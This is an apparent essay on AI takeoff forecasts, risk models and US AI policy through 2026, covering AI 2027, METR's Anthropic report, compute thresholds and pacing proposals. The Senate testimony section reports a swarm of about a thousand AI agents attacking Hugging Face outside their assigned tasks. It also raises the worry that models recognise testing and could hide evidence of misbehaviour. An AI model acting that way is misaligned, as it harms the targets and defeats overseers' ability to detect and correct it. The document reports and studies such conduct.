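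*AI 2027* was partly a scenario and partly a forecast. It depicted one of many possible futures, but its stated goal was "predictive accuracy" and its title included a year. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Readers who took the year in the title as a firm prediction made a mistake similar to the one readers of *The Limits to Growth* had made with its table of oil reserves.

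Two models supported the story. The timing model started from the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 50 or 80 percent of the time. The team extended the trend in time horizons until it reached a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's best programmers, with 30 copies per programmer, each working 30 times as fast. They had to judge what time horizon this required and whether the trend would accelerate.

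For the takeoff model, the team estimated how long human researchers working alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. For example, they thought humans would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If AI makes research 5 times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast at the end, the four years shrink to about five months. No one had measured the four years or the speed-ups.

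In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the timing model. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. AI's current abilities, which were supposed to anchor the forecast, hardly affected the date.

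In its defence, the team argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the curve has to go vertical at some point. That is a fair reason to expect an upward bend, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure. titotal also found that a curve on a widely shared chart had not come from the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that error in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

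### The AI Futures Model

The team's replacement, published in December 2025, combined timing and takeoff in one model with three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until it becomes an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it equals the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. The inputs include the growth of computing power and staff, METR's time horizons, and how quickly taste improves. The team wrote that only some of the values come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

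With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the new model projected a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old timing model had projected one in January 2027 when the trend bent upwards. Roughly two years of this five-year delay came from reducing how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug in this part. Another year came from including computing power for experiments, and another from slower projected growth in computers and staff. Changes to other inputs, mostly about the time horizon, added the last year.

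Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an *r* of about 2 in the simple loop. In the new model's median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.8. The doublings still got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, so the results fall on both sides of the threshold.

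Kokotajlo worried about how much the dates depended on the time horizon required for full automation of coding. He wrote that he did not know whether it was one month or 100 years. If the trend was exponential instead of bending upwards, his date moved five years later, to 2034. In April 2026 he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists this as one of four reasons his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

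### August 2026: a forecast with three inputs

The time horizon was also becoming harder to measure, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the best systems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder, from AI companies' revenue and from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Their simplest uplift model is easy to check. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that replacing all programmers corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

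log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and leads to May 2028. His evidence for an uplift of 2 was very mixed. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had surveyed its employees and got an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the automated coder to the spring of 2030.

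The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. The team's own forecasts still differed widely:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
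| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on models, computing power and staff (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

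AI's contribution is then roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7. Other analyses of the same index, and another guess about AI's share, change the result a good deal:

| Analysis | Speed of progress | AI's part, if it caused 80% of the acceleration | If it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.45 |
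| Highest | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.95 |

Outsiders cannot easily choose between the rows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. AP's summary (2026) omitted this limit and said Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

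Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the 1.7 figure had surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 percent. If METR was right, AI's contribution had reached a level that the *AI 2027* scenario places five months later.

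They kept their equations and looked only at the simulations that agreed with METR. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. At that milestone, a company would rather rely wholly on AI than on the best human team without it. The date was later when they also required a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All of them now thought the milestone would probably come in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

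Filtering the simulations is reasonable if the equations are right and the true inputs were unusual. But a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the equations. The team looked for faults in them but reached no firm conclusion, and published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation for the acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

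Tadepalli also doubts what employees report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of as much as 12. By Greenblatt's equation, even a factor of 7 would mean that the company would rather lose 91 percent of its computing power for experiments than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about this trade-off, the median answer was 30 percent, which implies a factor of only about 1.3. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead uses the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021 to 2024, to infer that researchers work more than twice as fast. This inference assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

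**Taste and judgement.** The AI Futures Model depends heavily on research taste, where the evidence for a fast takeoff is weak. Later in November, METR published another study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. Companies train AI by rewarding right answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but is harder when nobody can check the answer quickly. The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in earlier data. Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, except on a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup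 that companies had not focused on in training.

AI looks even less capable in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times the 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. The two measures are not quite comparable, because METR's benchmark tasks are self-contained, while employees may give AI jobs that lack context or cannot be done at all. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies. But most research resembles the employees' messier jobs, so a model fitted to benchmarks could predict too early a date for when AI can do research.

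Finally, an AI that is superhuman at AI research might still lack the data to master law, medicine or management. Tadepalli points out that METR's report contains no evidence about this step from AI research to other fields, which is what people with long and short timelines disagree about most.

### The forecasts so far

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with events and found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July, newer data suggested 75 percent. Some of the individual results were:

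| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | Correct curve from the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same | Wrongly drawn curve | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

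This is a respectable record for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction, although the forecasters graded it themselves. The record covers only the period leading up to takeoff. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's year of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and we can't tell from 2025 results whether it will happen.

The forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was 2030 in April 2025, mid-2032 in December, and January 2030 by August 2026. Three months later, the whole team expected a harder milestone in 2027. Much of the shift to 2032 came from correcting the model, and much of the shift to 2027 came from one report with most of its best evidence redacted. Estimates of ozone loss swung about as widely, but mostly because chemists were measuring reaction rates.

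Other forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months considered that prediction much too conservative. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

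Many people still expect a much longer wait. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The two questions describe nearly the same abilities, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, even Mowshowitz (2026), who takes a fast takeoff seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

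### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

A date for superhuman AI does not tell a government how dangerous it would be. The best-known attempt to calculate the danger is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke one route to disaster into six steps. Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts with advanced skill, at an affordable cost | 65% |
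| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power in unintended ways but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some such systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

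The result is a 5 percent risk, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 percent the next year. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, small disagreements about each step can change the result a lot. Probabilities of 80, 90, 60, 80 and 60 percent for the first five steps would give a 20 percent risk, while 50, 70, 25, 50 and 25 percent would give 1 percent. Carlsmith's reviewers estimated the steps themselves, and their totals varied far more, from 0.00002 percent to over 77 percent.

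Some critics say that long chains of steps produce misleadingly low totals. To judge the fifth step, a person has to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and ask what else must be true there. Many people probably give a number closer to what they would expect today. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse. Other critics think the early steps seem more certain than they are. Still, separate steps let two people find where they disagree, which a single number for "the risk from AI" does not.

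### Asking experts about extinction

The same 2023 survey, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was. The median answer was 5 percent. Researchers whose question specified human inability to control AI as the cause gave a median of 10 percent. A disaster from one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording evidently affected the answers.

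In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and specialists together for months and rewarded them for persuading one another, but neither group changed its estimates much. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The superforecasters' better general record is a reason to prefer their estimate, but they have done badly at predicting the speed of AI progress, the one part of the question that events have tested. Those errors don't show that their risk estimate is wrong, though people who expect AI to be weak will naturally expect little harm from it.

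### Models of misuse

Models of cyberattacks and weapons deal with nearer and more familiar events. They usually calculate

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

and split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, much as engineers do with event trees for reactors. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. The whole attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 percent, it succeeds 8 percent of the time, two and a half times as often. AI may also attract more attackers and let each of them try more often, and these effects multiply too.

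SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of this kind for cyberattacks in December 2025. Its researchers asked experts, and AI systems simulating experts, how an AI's score on hacking benchmarks would change each factor, then combined the answers by running simulations. Some of the starting values are better founded than anything in a takeoff model because security firms have records of real attacks, but the estimates of how a benchmark score affects a criminal's chance of success are still mostly judgement.

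There are very few biological weapons cases to learn from. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 percent if governments also required screening of DNA orders and companies put strong safeguards on their models. Nobody can check the 0.3 percent, but the difference between the experts' estimates suggests that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that a model released in April 2025 already did.

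## What AI models have changed in policy so far

Governments have made many decisions about AI since 2023, but there is little evidence that takeoff or risk models led to any of them. Lawmakers have relied more on the rule of thumb that AI systems become more capable as companies use more computing power to train them. The largest shift in American AI policy came in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic built a system that was very good at breaking into computers.

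### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a given number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A developer can estimate that number as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of adjustable weights in the system and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold and below California's.

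| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with extra duties for the largest companies | In force since January 2026 |

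Lawmakers chose computing power because of scaling laws, the finding that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as its training computation grows. The EU act's preamble lists training computation as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities. There is therefore good documentary evidence that scaling research influenced policy, since the decisions are dated and the text includes both the reasoning and the threshold.

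Nobody derived the American threshold of 10²⁶ training operations from an estimate of the danger. Scaling laws predict how well a system guesses the next word, and no accepted equation converts that prediction into the chance that the system helps somebody build a weapon. The ozone treaty's value for each chemical, by contrast, came from a model of the harm. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading system of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold was high enough to exempt existing systems but cover the next generation.

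Training computation also becomes a worse proxy as software improves. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a level of performance that required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would require about 4 × 10²⁴ by October 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

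The count also misses improvements made after training, such as letting a system work longer on each problem or connecting it to other software. Specialised systems may be dangerous at a much smaller size. The 2023 order addressed one such case with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this and defend the number as an easy first filter. A company knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, and the threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to test their systems. This defence is reasonable if somebody keeps the number up to date. The European Commission can change its threshold and designate models below it. A California state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

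Congress could still override California's law. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That month, OpenAI proposed writing the California law and similar ones from New York and Illinois into federal law and then pre-empting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Congress had not settled the matter by early December.

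### AI 2027 reaches the White House

*AI 2027* is the takeoff forecast with the strongest evidence of having reached the top of a government. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, and Axios' *First look* also reported that he had. When Douthat asked whether the United States might pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause.

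The scenario therefore meets one test of influence, because a decision-maker had seen it, but no known decision followed. The administration mostly continued to oppose regulation. In April 2026, its officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

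In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, gave later dates for advanced AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and others complained that the scenario's title had misled them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, wrote that Krishnan felt he had been "sold a bill of goods" (Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*).

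The team replied that 2027 had been its most likely year, not its median. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to 2026, 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028 and 10 percent to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 45 percent, so the median falls in 2029. The defence is statistically sound, but it does not help an official who remembers only the title, which the team chose.

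Krishnan's complaint also looked different a year later, because the same forecasters had gone back to 2027 as the probable year for a superhuman AI researcher.

Marcus went further and argued that the United States had built its whole AI policy around the idea behind the scenario. *AI 2027* is unlikely to bear much of the responsibility, because it came out in April 2025, after the policy had already shifted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January, and in February Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials may already have believed that very powerful AI was close, but they did not get that belief from the scenario.

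### Mythos and the plan to review AI before release

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of companies early access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

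Officials then revived an idea they had mocked under President Biden, that the government should examine powerful models before companies release them. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, early access to their models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him.

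The Trump administration drafted an order under which companies could voluntarily submit AI models for testing up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May while executives were on their way to the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied him at the last minute. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

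Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version, which cut the review from 90 days to 30, as Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the review in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".
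3. Developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had ruled this out too, so Sacks was objecting to what the system might become.

A test of hacking ability is a better trigger than training computation, because it measures the danger directly and does not go out of date when software improves. The drawback is secrecy. The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments.

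The administration finished the detailed framework in August but told a handful of companies that it would not publish it, Semafor reported. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Critics on the left and right call the result licensing in all but name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to write clear rules that companies can challenge in court.

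On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "super intelligence".

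The case that Mythos changed policy is strong because the change can be dated to the June order, officials had used the system themselves, and the same administration had scrapped a similar policy 16 months earlier. Mythos was probably not the only cause. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes Mythos as part of the inspiration for the shelved draft, and The Information also points to public worry about jobs and electricity prices. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

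None of these accounts credits a takeoff forecast with changing policy. This is a guess, but years of warnings may have helped officials see sooner why Mythos mattered, which would count as conceptual influence.

### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

The day after the accord, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. He put the chance that companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He presented this as a personal guess and did not describe the model behind his team's forecasts.

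Most of the talk was about what would follow. If companies automated AI research, they would have swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. That swarm had about a thousand agents, which knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo feared that people might not notice similar misbehaviour by more capable systems, because these increasingly recognise when they are being tested and could use their hacking skills to hide the evidence. He also complained that METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate one such incident.

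He asked for much more transparency and for a shift in how companies use their computers. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and he suggested 10 percent as an example of a better share. Greenblatt's equation, with its exponent of 0.45 for computing power, gives a rough idea of the effect. With a fifth of the computing power and the same labour, research would run at

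0.2^0.45 ≈ 0.48

or about half its former speed. AI researchers run on the same computers, however. If AI did all the work and its labour also fell to a fifth, research would run at only a fifth of its former speed.

Senators heard a short timeline in testimony from one of its best-known advocates, but no American law yet contains a number from a takeoff model. The nearest thing is a waiting period that Amodei, who heads an AI company, proposed to lawmakers two months later.

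### Using takeoff models to compare policies

By late 2026 the AI Futures Project was using its takeoff model to estimate how much delay different policies would cause. Its researchers run the model with and without a restriction and compare the dates. Errors that shift both dates by the same amount cancel out, but the estimated delay still depends on the most disputed input, which is how much AI speeds up AI research.

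On 30 November Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. A qualified agency could extend this period. The simplest way to simulate this is to let research continue during the wait with help only from older AI.

Suppose that each new generation of AI takes eight months of work at today's speed and doubles the speed of research. If researchers can use each generation as soon as they finish it, the first five take 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months. If they have to wait two months before using each one, they finish the first in month 8, keep working at the old speed until month 10, and finish the second in month 13 instead of month 12.

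| Generation | Finished without a wait (month) | Finished with a two-month wait (month) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Third | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Fourth | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Fifth | 15.5 | 19 | 3.5 |

The delay is at first shorter than the time between AI generations, but it becomes longer once new generations arrive less than two months apart. From then on, the researchers are always working with AI that is more than one generation old.

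The full model gives a similar pattern. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a wait of 60 to 90 days delays a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Estimates for the same policy can therefore differ by a factor of two just because they refer to different milestones. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

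The effect of the wait also depends on its rules. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists several choices, including what the wait blocks and whether it starts with the first version of a model or the last. Lifland's simulation assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, which he called generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many smaller improvements without waiting.

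Anthropic also acted on its own. It decided to delay training its next model by six weeks, and to try a 14-day wait before using new models for research. The six-week delay sounds like the bigger sacrifice, but the model gives the opposite result:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
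| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on computing power for improving AI, from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion" |

Postponing the run adds so little delay because it happens once and the company's other research continues. When training starts, it can use whatever the researchers have discovered in the meantime. Lifland thought the model slightly understated this delay. The 14-day figure assumes that Anthropic keeps up the wait throughout takeoff, but the company has only promised an experiment.

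The estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Under the plan, companies would log how they use their computing power, publish the share used for each kind of work, and let an independent auditor check the figures. In an example of a company's accounts, 64 percent of computing power goes to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean called the one-year figure rough and said they were not very confident in any detail of the plan. One difficulty is deciding which work counts, since much safety research also makes AI more capable.

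All of these delays could partly reverse. A company barred from using its best methods or models can still accumulate them, so progress may jump when the restriction ends. Forecasters call this stored-up progress an overhang. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses it in connection with a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

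They supported a perplexity limit but found an easy way to cheat it. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. A perplexity limit measures ability more directly than a compute threshold does, but companies have more ways to manipulate it.

There is no good evidence that these calculations have changed a decision. The AI Futures Project had written about waiting periods before Amodei proposed one, so it may have influenced him. But it published its estimates for his proposal a day after his essay, and it prefers a longer wait. The estimates are still useful to a legislator because they rank the options. The ranking is probably more reliable than the number of days, though it comes from one group's model.

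### Do short timelines feed the race?

Marcus called *AI 2027* and similar work "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise enormous sums from investors who believe that very powerful AI is close. Governments could react similarly. An official who accepts that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but doubts that it will escape control, would naturally conclude that the country should build it first. The Pentagon similarly used nuclear winter as an argument for the missile shield that Sagan opposed.

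Vance's answer about China shows how this can happen. He had read a scenario in which a race leads to disaster, and the race was his reason for doubting that the United States could pause. The forecasters' own advice allows the same reasoning. They want the United States to pause AI research and seek an international agreement, but if China seems determined to race regardless, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. A government that thinks China is close behind could take that as permission to go nearly as fast as before.

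The evidence that the forecasts caused any of this is weak. The companies and the administration were already racing before *AI 2027* appeared. Sacks has his own reasons for wanting to beat China, and AI companies can point investors to their revenue. Mowshowitz makes a better-founded charge against Anthropic, that it induces others to race by racing to build superintelligence. That charge would hold even if nobody published forecasts, because it concerns the company's actions.

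Keeping a short timeline secret would also have drawbacks, since companies would still know how fast their systems were improving while the public and most legislators would not. The forecasters have tried to reduce the risk by proposing a remedy along with the warning. In July 2026 they published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

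## What makes officials believe or dismiss a model

Most officials who receive a forecast of AI takeoff cannot check its equations. They have to judge it by other signs, such as who built it, whether those people have been right before, and whether it is relevant to a question the officials face. Social scientists have studied these signs for decades, but they have run most of their experiments on the public rather than on officials.

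### Relevant, credible and fair

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues, argues that scientific advice influences policy when its audience finds it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (fairly produced, with regard for everyone's interests).

An earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), explains why advice needs all three qualities. If one scientist advises one official, the advice mainly has to be salient, meaning that it answers the right question. If a second scientist disagrees, credibility matters too, because the official has to decide whom to believe. If a second official with other interests joins in, so does legitimacy, because both officials will ask whether the process was fair to them. The governments meant to use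 the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely ignored it because it did not address their questions. In the early years of the IPCC, developing countries doubted its fairness because so few of their scientists took part.

Cash and colleagues argued that a study needs a minimum level of each quality, and that having more of one does not make up for too little of another. The qualities can also conflict. When officials help choose the questions, a study becomes more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect political interference.

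The group reached these conclusions by comparing cases, including water management in the United States, international crop research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings, puts the number at more than 30. Comparing cases is a reasonable way to find what successful advice has in common, but it is weak evidence of cause because the researchers already knew which advice had succeeded. They also did not say how much of each quality is enough, so anyone can explain an ignored report afterwards by saying it lacked one of the three. The framework is more useful as a checklist than for predicting which models officials will use.

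### Experiments on the public

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some participants read only that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Pooling the four online experiments gave these effects, in standard deviations:

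| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

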